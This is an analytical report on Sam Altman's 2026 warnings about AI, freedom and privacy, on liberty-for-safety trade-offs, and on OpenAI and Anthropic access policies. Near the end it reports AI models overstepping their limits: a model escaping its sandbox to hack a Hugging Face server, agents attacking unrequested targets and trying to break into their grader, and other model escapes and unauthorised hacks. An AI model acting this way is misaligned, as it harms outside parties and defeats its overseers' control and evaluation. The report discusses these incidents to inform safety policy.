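# Sam Altman's warning that AI could bring comfort and wealth at the cost of freedom and privacy

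## What Altman said about comfort, freedom and privacy

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. He co-founded it in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory, and it is now one of a handful of firms that build the most capable AI. During 2026 Altman warned repeatedly that AI could cost people their freedom. One version of the warning, which appeared in the Polish press in September, was roughly that AI will make people comfortable and rich, and that in return they will give up their liberty and privacy, an exchange this report calls "the bargain". It is less certain than the headlines suggest that Altman ever described it in quite those terms.

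Altman uses a few technical terms in nearly everything he says on the subject. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time; OpenAI's public one in September 2026 was Astra. An AI agent is a system that takes a goal and works through the steps by itself, for example by writing and running code or operating a computer, whereas a plain chatbot only answers the question it is given.

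Altman has promised for years that AI will bring comfort and wealth. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that agents able to do "real cognitive work" had already arrived and that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He added that with those two things "(and good governance)", people could in theory have anything else. Much of his warning since then has been about the need for good governance.

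### The golden cage report

On 26 September 2026 the technology section of the Polish news portal Interia published an article by Krzysztof Sulikowski headed "A golden cage under AI's control". In browsers, the GeekWeek page is titled *AI zabierze nam wolność i prywatność. Szef OpenAI ostrzegł ludzkość* ("AI will take away our freedom and privacy. The head of OpenAI has warned humanity"). Sulikowski promises Altman's authentic statements to readers who suspect that such stories are invented. In his opening paragraph he attributes to Altman a vision of a world in which we will have to give up freedom and privacy for material plenty and convenience, and in which AI will probably end the world anyway. A later sub-heading, in quotation marks, reads "A perfect surveillance state. There will be no privacy."

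No interview with that wording has turned up in English or Polish, though Altman spoke in public so often that month that one may still surface. But Sulikowski refers to Altman's "statements" in the plural, and several parts of the article match older remarks that were unrelated to one another. The article therefore looks like a round-up. If so, 26 September is the date of the article and can't be used to date Altman's remarks.

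Interia's summary says that coming AI tools will watch users constantly, recording their screens and conversations and building a digital record of their private lives. The OECD's *OpenAI CEO Warns of Potential Privacy Risks in Future ChatGPT Capabilities* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents and hazards, covers an August announcement in which Altman said that future versions of ChatGPT might monitor screens, record calls and draw on extensive personal data. The entry adds that users could control what the system sees, which Interia's summary omits. Altman was describing a product he wants to build, but Sulikowski set it beside warnings about the loss of civil liberties, where it reads as another warning.

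In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman joked to an audience that AI would "probably, most likely" lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. People have quoted the line ever since, and *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated it in June 2026. Sulikowski's sentence has the same "probably" and the same "lead to the end of the world". The joke is much the most likely source, though the match doesn't prove it, and its reappearance in June would explain how an eleven-year-old joke was taken for a current forecast. The article also gives estimates of between 20 and 70 per cent for the chance that AI annihilates humanity, but these come from other technology leaders, including Elon Musk and representatives of the data-analysis company Palantir.

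Altman's closest English remark on record to the one about a perfect surveillance state comes from a comedian's podcast, released more than a year before the Polish article.

### The warnings in order

The worry about who gets to decide goes back at least to 2023. In a post that year on the governance of superintelligence, OpenAI argued that people around the world should settle the limits and defaults of AI systems democratically, and admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for doing so. Freedom in the more everyday sense, freedom from being watched and managed, came in with a blog post that Altman published in February 2025 under the title "Three Observations". Fox Business' *AI will help lower prices, but could be used by authoritarian governments* picked out both of its halves. Altman expected many goods to become cheaper. He also saw a danger that authoritarian governments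 would use AI to control their populations through "mass surveillance and loss of autonomy". (Mass surveillance is the collection and analysis of information about a whole population, not only about suspects.)

Altman had already written about both comfort and the loss of freedom in early 2025, but he had not yet suggested that people would accept one in exchange for the other. In his post, cheap goods came from progress in general, and surveillance came from governments that misused it.

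Altman spoke more directly about the subject in two appearances in July 2025. In one, on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, he said he was "very afraid" of what AI would do for surveillance. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, he reasoned that governments will want to monitor how people use AI to stop them making bombs or biological weapons, and that this will lead to more surveillance than ever before. The article also uses the phrase "surveillance state" in summarising him, and a paraphrase like that could well have become a quotation when translated into Polish. Altman told Von that people would lose privacy for the sake of safety, rather than comfort.

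It did come up in his remarks at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*, dates these to 22 July, two days before his own article on the Von interview. Altman told the bankers about young people who felt unable to make any decision without first consulting ChatGPT. Even if the advice was excellent, he said, there would be something bad and dangerous about a society collectively choosing to live as the AI told it to. People in this scenario give up their own judgement because relying on AI is so convenient, not because anyone forces them to. Of his 2025 remarks, this is the closest in spirit to the golden cage, though it concerns judgement and leaves out wealth and privacy.

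In an April 2026 post, which Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes at length, Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". He did not want power over AI to become too concentrated, and he thought it important that "the democratic process remains more powerful than companies". On 26 July 2026, in an interview with the channel Relentless, he called this danger "AI authoritarianism", by which he means rule by a few people, companies or states through their control of AI. In his February 2025 post he had written about governments. He now included companies, and OpenAI is one of the few that could fit the description.

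On 23 August 2026, Altman spoke with the podcaster David Senra for over an hour, mostly about business. 凤凰网's *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026), a long transcript on the Chinese portal Ifeng, lists his view of human autonomy among the topics. In Chinese renderings of the conversation, Altman imagines would-be benevolent dictators offering the public the bargain, or something very close to it: you will be comfortable and well off, and we will run things. Of his known statements, this is the closest to the Interia version.

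No report found so far prints the original English wording of that passage. The conversation took place in English and the recording is public, but the passage given here has been translated into Chinese and back, so its general meaning is reliable but its phrasing is not. English-language reports did print lines that seem related. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Altman told Senra many people were so nervous about AI escaping human control that they felt a need to protect the world. He then voiced their conclusion: "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety." His own position was that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future", which TechRadar quoted two days later in its headline, *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*.

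Two details of the English version affect how the Chinese one should be read. First, people in the English quotation give up liberty for safety, whereas the dictators in the Chinese passage offer comfort and wealth. A person could refuse one of these trades and accept the other, so it is a mistake to treat the two lines as translations of each other. Second, Altman speaks the sentence about liberty in the voice of someone he disagrees with. Wheatley thinks he had in mind Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, although Altman names nobody in the quoted words. He does the same thing in an undated remark reported by gentic.news, where an imaginary speaker promises people "some basic income" while telling them that they will not really have a role. Altman then adds his own view, "that is horrible." Dropping the inner quotation marks from such a sentence, which can easily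 happen in a summary and even more easily in a translation, makes Altman appear to propose what he is attacking.

In September, OpenAI was about to release Astra, and within days one of its unreleased systems solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. At a G20 innovation meeting in North Carolina on 2 September, Altman told Axios (2026) that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon and that they would be "sobering for everybody". He was talking about capability and did not mention a loss of freedom. His clearest written statement on freedom that month was a post on X. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reported it on 14 September, twelve days before the Interia article.

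In the post, Altman names two ways in which AI progress "could go very badly". One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot correct. The other is concentration of power, in which a small group gains so much control over AI, and through it over everybody else, that nobody can check them. If one person or company used an extraordinarily powerful AI to "impress their worldview onto everyone else", he wrote, the results could be "extremely dystopian". He saw a "narrow middle path" between the two dangers. The post is the best-documented candidate for a September warning about freedom, but it differs from the Polish report. It describes a powerful party imposing its worldview, not people giving up freedom in return for benefits, and the quoted passages contain nothing about comfort, wealth or privacy.

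A day later, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he talked mainly about when a company should pause, which had become a pressing question after one of OpenAI's systems broke out of its test environment in July. At Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, he said that "the world is right to be afraid". *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says* (Constantin, 2026) makes clear that Altman meant fear of AI's power. The statement is strong but vague, because people afraid of losing their jobs and people afraid of extinction could both feel that it justified their fear.

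In November Altman spoke about control. Early in the month he warned against surrendering decisions to advanced systems, as Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* reported. On the podcast of the Indian interviewer Raj Shamani, he again described two ways in which AI could go "really wrong", one of them the loss of control over our own future. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* took its title from his remark that such a loss could not be undone. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for deliberate choices to "preserve individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future". Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) quotes a message posted on X the same day that called for limits on how far superintelligence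 may outstrip people.

Altman emphasized privacy less over time. It was prominent in his remarks of February and July 2025, when he had governments in mind. In his public warnings of autumn 2026, he focused on the risk of losing control over the future and barely mentioned privacy. The Polish headline combines these two worries and adds material comfort. Among Altman's own remarks, only the Senra passage comes close to combining all three, and in it he is imitating someone else.

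### Warning, predicting and approving

Reports of Altman's remarks tend not to distinguish between warning that an outcome is possible and ought to be prevented, predicting that it will happen, and finding it acceptable. Interia's page mixes the first two. In the summary, humanity "may" give up its freedoms without noticing; in the opening paragraph, we "will have to" give them up; and in the browser title, AI "will take" them.

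Altman has clearly warned that AI could bring comfort at the cost of freedom and privacy, but there is little evidence that he predicts it will. The strongest evidence is his February 2025 post, which described surveillance by authoritarian governments as the other likely path if AI did not develop towards giving individuals more power. That forecast is conditional, and he offered it as a reason for giving individuals more power. His unconditional forecasts are usually cheerful. He told Senra that the world was about to see the greatest boom in small businesses ever, which would be an odd thing to expect if he thought people were about to lose their freedom. In *The Gentle Singularity* he supposed that people in the 2030s would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He also told Theo Von that "no one knows what happens next."

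There is also some reason to discount Altman's forecasts. In the Senra interview, he admitted that after GPT-4's release in 2023 he had expected the software industry to change radically much sooner than it did. Companies kept buying from the same suppliers, and people kept working as they always had. He was rather glad, since inertia makes the transition gentler. If he misjudged how fast firms would change their software, there is little reason to rely on his predictions of when, or whether, whole populations will trade away their liberties.

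Reporting has been least precise about whether Altman approves of trading freedom for comfort, and he is partly to blame. At the beginning of October he told Politico's *Decoded* that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI. *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* (Forster, 2026) presented this as a chilling trade-off, with a standfirst about the "bargain" humans should strike. *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (Tangermann, 2026) went further by using the word "suffer". Because the remark came a week after the Interia article, it could easily be mistaken for an admission that Altman wants people to give up freedom for comfort.

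Altman's acceptance of "some bad things" doesn't imply giving up freedom or privacy. Societies also accept some harm from cars and electricity for the sake of their benefits. His remark may even reflect a preference for liberty. In August he refused to trade a lot of liberty for safety, which means living with somewhat less safety, and "some bad things" would then be a consequence of keeping AI widely available. This is an inference from two interviews six weeks apart, but it fits his words better than the reading that he has come to accept the dictators' offer. The remark is harder to reconcile with what he had told Fortune in September, that "we will not put the world in harm's way". The two statements are consistent if he was talking about catastrophe to Fortune and about ordinary misuse in the later remark.

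Altman has spoken against this bargain, calling a life of basic income without a role horrible. OpenAI's position is a little more flexible. In its published principles, the company promises to explain when and why those principles change, and gives as an example that it can imagine future periods in which it would have to trade off some empowerment.

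## Altman's case for liberty over safety and comfort

Altman makes his argument against the bargain in pieces, across his interviews of 2026 and the statement of principles he wrote for OpenAI that April. In its strongest form it runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: Powerful AI creates a risk of loss of control and a risk of concentration of power.

Altman also argues that fear of losing control leads people to accept concentrated power, because leaving AI to a small and careful group looks like the safe choice.

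Premise 3: Those who then hold the power will offer everyone else health, wealth and entertainment in return for their say in the future.

Premise 4: When societies have traded liberty for safety, they have lost by it in the long run.

Conclusion: Developers should spread AI widely, and people in general should steer it.

Few people in the field would dispute that both risks exist, but Altman played one of them down for a while. In a September 2025 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said he "used to worry a lot" about AI concentrating power in a handful of people or companies. He had come to expect that it would instead make many people more capable, though he said his view might change again. By February 2026 it had changed, and Business Today (2026) reported him arguing that advanced AI in the hands of a single company or nation could create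 long-term global risks, and that democratization was the safest path. A sceptic could take the reversal as a sign that he is not firmly committed to the premise. But the models had also become much more powerful in the meantime, which is a good reason to resume worrying.

Premise 2 is the most distinctive part of the argument. Most people who list the dangers of AI treat loss of control and concentration of power as separate, but Altman thinks fear of the first can bring about the second. On this account, sincere people frightened of a catastrophe could produce a dictatorship that nobody wanted. The Patriot Act is some precedent for how quickly this can happen. The US Congress passed it within about six weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it widened the government's powers of search and surveillance. But frightened people may ask for a halt instead of asking for someone to take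 charge of AI. A ban on superintelligence that bound every company and government would leave nobody in possession of it, though somebody would have to enforce the ban. So the premise applies much less to people who want nobody to build AI than to people who want it in safe hands.

A group with sole control of very capable AI could keep people comfortable with medicine, money and amusement at little expense to itself, and contented people are easier to rule than resentful ones. Altman's imagined speaker makes this offer by promising a basic income but no real role. In the sequence above, though, people have already given up their liberty for safety by the time the offer comes, and comfort reconciles them to the result. The history of trades for safety can therefore show only whether people should have made that earlier trade, not whether comfort would be worth the loss of liberty.

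### Past trades of liberty for safety

Altman states the historical premise without qualification. Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*, a Cypriot article that draws on Business Insider, quotes him as saying that long-term harm had followed "every time" humanity sacrificed freedom for security. The quote may have been translated into Greek and back into English, so it would be unfair to rely too heavily on those two words. But his argument depends on a claim close to that strong, because if such trades sometimes turn out well, someone proposing one for AI can reply that this one will too.

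Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by an AI safety researcher, makes the more careful argument that a threat can be real and the response to it still a mistake. There were many Soviet spies in the United States during the McCarthy period, when officials and employers hounded suspected communists out of their jobs. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, was dealing with terrorist organisations when Edward Snowden worked there and leaked its secrets. The post argues that, in hindsight, giving up liberty for safety was not worth it in either case. By the same reasoning, proof that AI is dangerous would not by itself justify a particular restriction.

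The later history of the Patriot Act supports this. Section 215 of the Act let investigators demand business records. Congress set it to expire at the end of 2005 but repeatedly extended it. The NSA secretly used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, which the public learned only from Snowden in 2013. The following year the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the country in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress stopped the bulk collection in 2015, and the section finally lapsed in March 2020, more than eighteen years after the attacks. France, by contrast, wrote several of its emergency powers into ordinary law. It extended the state of emergency that followed the Paris attacks of November 2015 six times, and parliament passed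 the law just before the emergency ended two years later.

Controls on nuclear material suggest that some limits on liberty are worth the safety they bring. Private citizens may not keep plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and nearly all states without nuclear weapons let international inspectors account for their nuclear material. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Alliances and cost also kept countries from building the bomb, but hardly anyone thinks the world would be better off without the controls. Altman could fairly answer that the same system concentrated power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five states as nuclear powers and asked the rest to renounce the weapons, and all five still have theirs more than half a century later.

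Quarantine has a mixed record. When SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, spread in 2003, doctors had no vaccine and no proven treatment. Health authorities isolated patients and told thousands of their contacts to stay at home. The outbreak was over by July, and the restrictions ended with it. But New York kept the cook Mary Mallon, a healthy carrier of typhoid, in isolation for a total of about 26 years. And during the Covid-19 pandemic, Singapore's government promised to use data from its tracing app only for tracing contacts, then disclosed in January 2021 that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. The Singapore case is small, but it is the closest of these to Altman's worry, because people handed over private information for one purpose and the state kept it available for another.

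Aviation is the hardest case for Altman's argument. Nobody may sell seats on an airliner that a regulator has not certified, or fly one without a licence. The statistician Arnold Barnett and a co-author calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines and navigation account for part of that, but people still gave up very little liberty for an enormous gain in safety. The best reply on Altman's side is that the cost of certification is one reason new manufacturers struggle to enter the market for large airliners, which now come almost entirely from Airbus and Boeing.

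The historical premise is therefore false as a universal claim. People also remember the scandal from a failed surveillance programme but rarely notice when a crash is prevented, so an accurate count would probably include more successes than most people can name.

A weaker premise is still defensible. Trades of liberty for safety tend to go badly when they give a few people broad power over everyone else, when that power has no firm end date, and when outsiders can't find out whether it works. Bulk collection of phone records meets all three conditions, but aircraft certification meets hardly any of them, because its rules are public, they bind manufacturers and airlines more than passengers, and outsiders can use accident statistics to check whether they work.

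The weaker premise supports only part of Altman's conclusion. A laboratory with sole possession of superintelligence would hold about the broadest power imaginable, indefinitely, and nobody could check it. History gives good grounds for refusing that, but no comparable grounds for refusing tests or licences for dangerous models, provided that the rules are public and somebody can repeal them. Nor does history show that developers should spread AI as widely as possible. To support that conclusion, Altman also needs to show two things that are not historical claims: that wide access doesn't make loss of control much more likely, and that no system of checks on a few holders of AI would restrain them as well as spreading it widely would.

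### How the remedies would work

OpenAI's principles of 26 April 2026, which Altman signed, are the company's most formal statement of the alternative. In them, OpenAI describes a choice between a few companies holding power through their control of superintelligence and people holding it "in a decentralized way". The five headings are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The principles and Altman's interviews together contain four remedies, which work in rather different ways.

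Wide access comes first. If nearly everyone can use general-purpose AI, no small group has a monopoly on what it can do, and people can use it to start companies, check official claims or defend themselves against others who have it. Access depends on price as much as permission, so the principles present OpenAI's huge spending on data centres as a way to make the technology cheap. They also call for democratic processes, not just AI laboratories, to settle key decisions about AI.

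ChatGPT gives people access to a model that OpenAI can alter or withdraw. With open weights, by contrast, a developer publishes a model's learned parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run it and no company can take it back. OpenAI signed a letter with Microsoft, Meta, Google and others urging Washington not to restrict such models, according to Politis. But Wheatley noted in SiliconANGLE that OpenAI's most powerful models remain closed, and that the two open-weight models it released in 2025 are much less capable. By Altman's own standard, the access OpenAI mostly sells spreads the benefits of AI much further than it spreads control over it.

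Altman opposes a single superintelligence (Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*). Cheeky Pint is the interview series of John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. This view fits closely with what Altman has said elsewhere about one person or company imposing a worldview on everyone. Whoever controls the only superintelligence has no rival to fear, and if it goes wrong, nothing else is strong enough to stop it. If there were many systems of similar strength, the others would counter abuse or error in any one of them.

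Spreading power across many AI systems works only if the systems differ from one another. If one owner runs a thousand copies of one model, that owner still holds all their power, and models from different companies may share the same fault if the companies train them in the same way. Having several rival superintelligences would also create more chances of losing control of one, so Altman's remedy for concentration of power could raise the other risk he worries about. How much it would raise that risk is an open technical question.

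The third remedy is to release AI in steps. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment, and the principles trace it to GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose weights the company was at first nervous about publishing. Altman thinks the worry was misplaced, but it led OpenAI to the method. The company releases a somewhat stronger model, people find uses and abuses for it, the company corrects what goes wrong, and everyone has time to adjust before the next one. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), the business site Huxiu's Chinese account of the Senra interview, describes him as preferring real use, accident reports and constant revision to working through the social consequences in a laboratory. He offered ChatGPT's billion users as evidence that this works. TechRadar reported that he also said in the interview that he wanted society and the models to "co-evolve".

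Aviation improved in much this way, as investigators studied one crash after another. But the method depends on accidents that are small enough to survive and visible enough to study. ChatGPT's record shows that the method can handle bad advice, fraud and similar harms from models much weaker than those OpenAI now builds. That record is weaker evidence about a system that acts on its own. The OpenAI system that escaped in July got into another company's computers while OpenAI was still evaluating it, and a careful schedule of public releases does nothing about accidents that happen before release.

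Finally, Altman wants society to accept some harm while it builds up its defences, which is roughly what the principles mean by resilience. Their example is a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen. No laboratory can deal with that alone, so the principles call for countermeasures that work against any pathogen. In software security, the process is already under way. Altman told Collison that models were finding serious flaws in software all over the internet, including in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. He expected more such flaws than even specialists do. He proposed using the same models to redesign routers, operating systems and applications from the ground up, a job that would have seemed insane two years earlier. The plan is plausible, but attackers can use such models too, and they need only one flaw, while defenders have to replace whole systems.

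### "Some bad things"

Altman was most blunt about accepting harm from AI in his 4 October 2026 interview with Politico, for the first edition of its technology podcast and newsletter *Decoded*. The timing helps to explain the reaction. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, notes that the remark followed a summer in which OpenAI's models had carried out more than one unauthorised hack. In September, Dario Amodei had called for a worldwide slowdown in AI development, and Altman had agreed. Days before the interview appeared, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and other executives had signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House.

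Altman made the remark about "some bad things" when asked how OpenAI's view of regulation differed from Anthropic's. His reasons for accepting harm were the technology's benefits and "people having the agency", the second of which the more alarmed headlines left out. He would not take a deal that guaranteed no major hacks, no scams and no misuse, because he thought people would do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad. TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things"* (2026) also reports his admission that lighter regulation means some bad things will happen "as society figures out the resilience". The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic, took him to mean that the public should put up with harm so that AI companies can get rich.

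The general rule behind Altman's remark is that people should accept "bounded risks" that they understand, in exchange for benefits and liberty, but refuse "the really catastrophic risk". He counts a serious loss of control as catastrophic. He added that shutting people out in the name of safety was another way for things to "go horribly wrong".

虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a condensed Chinese version of the interview, includes a commentary that compares this rule to venture capital, where Altman worked for years as head of the start-up investor Y Combinator. A fund can survive many failures because each one can lose only the money invested in it. The commentary then raises what may be the best objection to the rule: people can't tell in advance how much harm a bad event could do. Accidents in AI training may look bounded only because somebody stopped them in time. An investor loses the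 fund's money, whereas the victim of an AI-assisted fraud may have gained very little from AI, and benefits to other people don't make up for that person's loss. Altman also gave no figures for the overall balance of benefit and harm.

According to 虎嗅网, Altman supports limits and testing for the most capable models but opposes licences for models one or two generations behind, even if some bad things happen as a result. But a model keeps its abilities as it ages. Astra will be just as able to break into computers after two newer models have overtaken it, and by then it would need no licence under his rule. He would presumably answer that society will have strengthened its defences by then. That may well be right for software flaws, which people can repair, but it is much less obvious for biological weapons.

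In the interview, Altman described his opponents as people who want one laboratory to control AI and share out the gains. He said he understood the view but called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's proposed rules would apply only to frontier models, according to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026). If so, the two companies' positions on which models to regulate are much closer than Altman suggested when he said there was "a lot of daylight" between them. His argument against a monopoly is strong, but a person can favour strict rules for frontier models without wanting a monopoly.

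### The limits Altman accepts

Altman is willing to restrict AI sometimes. He told Fortune in September 2026 that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible safety case, meaning an argument, supported by evidence, that people can control and monitor the model and that it will follow human intentions. OpenAI had already paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards. He also wanted all AI laboratories to follow common standards, and the United States and China to cooperate on safety rules even as they compete.

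OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's internal alignment evaluation, which tests whether a system behaves as people intend. According to 虎嗅网, Altman said a new model has to be more reliable than the last as well as smarter, with fewer unexpected side effects and closer adherence to the boundaries people set. He said such a system can read his private email and all his work documents, and that he would not give it to users unless he was sure it would stay within its permissions. In August OpenAI had backed a California law that requires AI companies to publish safety frameworks and report any loss of control, and had asked the state to also monitor models during development.

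All this fits the rule about bounded and catastrophic risks quite well, but it does not fit the claim that every trade of liberty for safety does harm in the long run. Withholding a useful model from a billion people is such a trade, if a mild one. The April principles allow for trading some empowerment "for more resilience". Under them, the company may also at times have to work with governments and other laboratories to solve serious safety problems before going further. Altman's real position is therefore a presumption in favour of liberty, which a large enough danger can override. That is easier to defend than the claim that every such trade does harm, but it brings him much nearer to the people he criticises, who mostly disagree with him about how large the danger is.

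Altman's argument also raises the question of who decides that a danger is large enough to justify holding a model back. In the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI chose the test, ran it, and acted on the result, and Altman declined to tell Politico exactly what it had measured. He said of the White House agreement that OpenAI would have done the same things without signing it. The decision to hold the model back may have been right, but a few people made it on behalf of everyone else, for safety reasons that outsiders could not examine. Altman has supported outside checks on such decisions. In May 2023 he advised Congress to create an agency that would license the most powerful models and could revoke those licences, and in September 2026 he promised outside testers the same access as OpenAI's own staff. An independent body that could overrule the company would address his objection to rule by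 a few better than the company's own restraint does, since that objection holds even when the few are careful and mean well.

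## The case for restricting powerful AI

Few people would kill thousands of strangers if they could, and most of those few have never had the skill. Someone who knows how to make a dangerous virus has usually spent years in laboratories and has colleagues, a career and a lot to lose. A model that could guide an untrained person through the same work would remove much of that protection. If only one in ten million people would use such a model for mass murder, a billion users would still include a hundred of them.

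Wide access also helps defenders, who greatly outnumber attackers, and this is roughly Altman's answer. So the case for restriction works only in fields where harm can spread faster than defenders can respond. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines overnight, but a new vaccine takes months to develop, test and manufacture even when everything goes well. In those fields, access ought to depend on who is asking. A vaccine laboratory could then get help with viruses that a stranger would be refused, much as a quarry company can buy explosives that most people can't.

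In 2023 and 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought binding rules were premature, because nobody knew quite what form the dangers would take and a law written in advance might have wasted everyone's effort. He changed his mind largely because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at finding security holes that he thought such models could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes regulating frontier models roughly as the United States regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a computing-power threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on those grounds.

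Amodei's analogy to aviation is a good one given the industry's safety record, but it is imperfect because engineers can learn how a wing fails by bending it until it breaks, while nobody yet has a comparably reliable test of whether a model will misbehave.

### How much of the warning Amodei shares

Amodei's essays don't read like the work of a would-be benevolent dictator, which is how Altman made his rival sound in August, if he had Amodei in mind. In the June essay, Amodei writes that powerful AI in the wrong hands "could be the ultimate tool of autocracy". He writes that an army of automated drones could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers might refuse. An AI could also infer the innermost details of each citizen's life from widely available information, he adds, and current civil-liberties law was not written with that in mind.

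He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stop government agencies from buying Americans' data from private companies for mass analysis. He would also entitle anyone facing legal or regulatory action to AI advice at least as capable as the government's. That last proposal addresses the problem by widening access to AI, which is quite close to Altman's thinking.

Amodei's concerns extend to companies like his own. He worries that AI will soon be so capable that it "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and he cites the East India Company as a firm that took on some characteristics of a state. He also says that people who lose their work to AI will need both an income and "meaning, purpose, and agency", and he thinks the second need is ultimately more important. Altman could agree with nearly all of this, even though their companies quarreled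 in November over handing decisions to AI.

Altman's warning has some force against Amodei's plans for foreign policy. Amodei's earlier essay *The Adolescence of Technology* aimed to map the dangers of powerful AI and begin a "battle plan". By June the plan included a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. He wants democracies to have that superiority because he fears that AI could make repression permanent, and he would require every member to adopt safeguards against it. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but until then the coalition would hold an enormous concentration of power, and everyone outside it would have to trust its safeguards without having any say in them.

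### One model, two levels of access

Anthropic already restricts its own strongest models. In April 2026, the company gave only about 50 partners, mostly American companies, access to Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of security holes in a short time (The Manila Times, *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model*, 2026). It wanted to give them a head start on hackers. In early June it gave access to about 150 more organisations around the world, and a week later it released a version for everyone.

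Fable 5, the public version, and Mythos 5, the restricted one, were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had more safeguards. Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards from Mythos 5 and gave it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. When a Fable 5 user asked about certain sensitive subjects, a less capable model answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests.

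The 5.2 versions, which Anthropic released on 9 November, keep this arrangement. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for beneficial work in those fields can apply through a verification programme for either life sciences or cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains who can join and divides access into three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. (A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before real attackers do.) Users of the free plan can't take part.

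Approval can come quickly. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) reports being blocked in the morning and approved by the afternoon under an earlier version of the cyber programme. According to the same newsletter, OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders at the end of April. Altman's company therefore accepts restricted access in at least one field.

Most people lose very little under such a scheme. A schoolteacher using Fable 5.2 has the same underlying model as a bank's security team, which is very different from one laboratory keeping AI to itself and sharing out the gains. But restricted access is itself a small trade of privacy for safety. The company's filters have to examine what people type, and because access depends on who is asking, the company has to identify users, though only those who want the less guarded version.

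### The Hugging Face breach and the November measures

Checking users' identities does not prevent harm that a model causes without being asked. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an older model on a benchmark when the model broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment intended to contain it, and hacked into a server at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Constantin reports that Altman called this the worst accident OpenAI had seen. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) described a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program grading their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

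Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The breach is only weak evidence for that forecast, but it does show that a leading company failed to contain its own model during a test. Amodei concedes that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents, and CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) also reports escapes by models from Google and Meta. These incidents are a strong reason for caution in training and testing, but they have much less bearing on who should be allowed to use a finished model, since no customer was involved. Altman drew a similar lesson when he told Axios that companies like his would now be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety".

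On 30 November Amodei announced what Anthropic would do about its own pace. The measure that attracted the most attention was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

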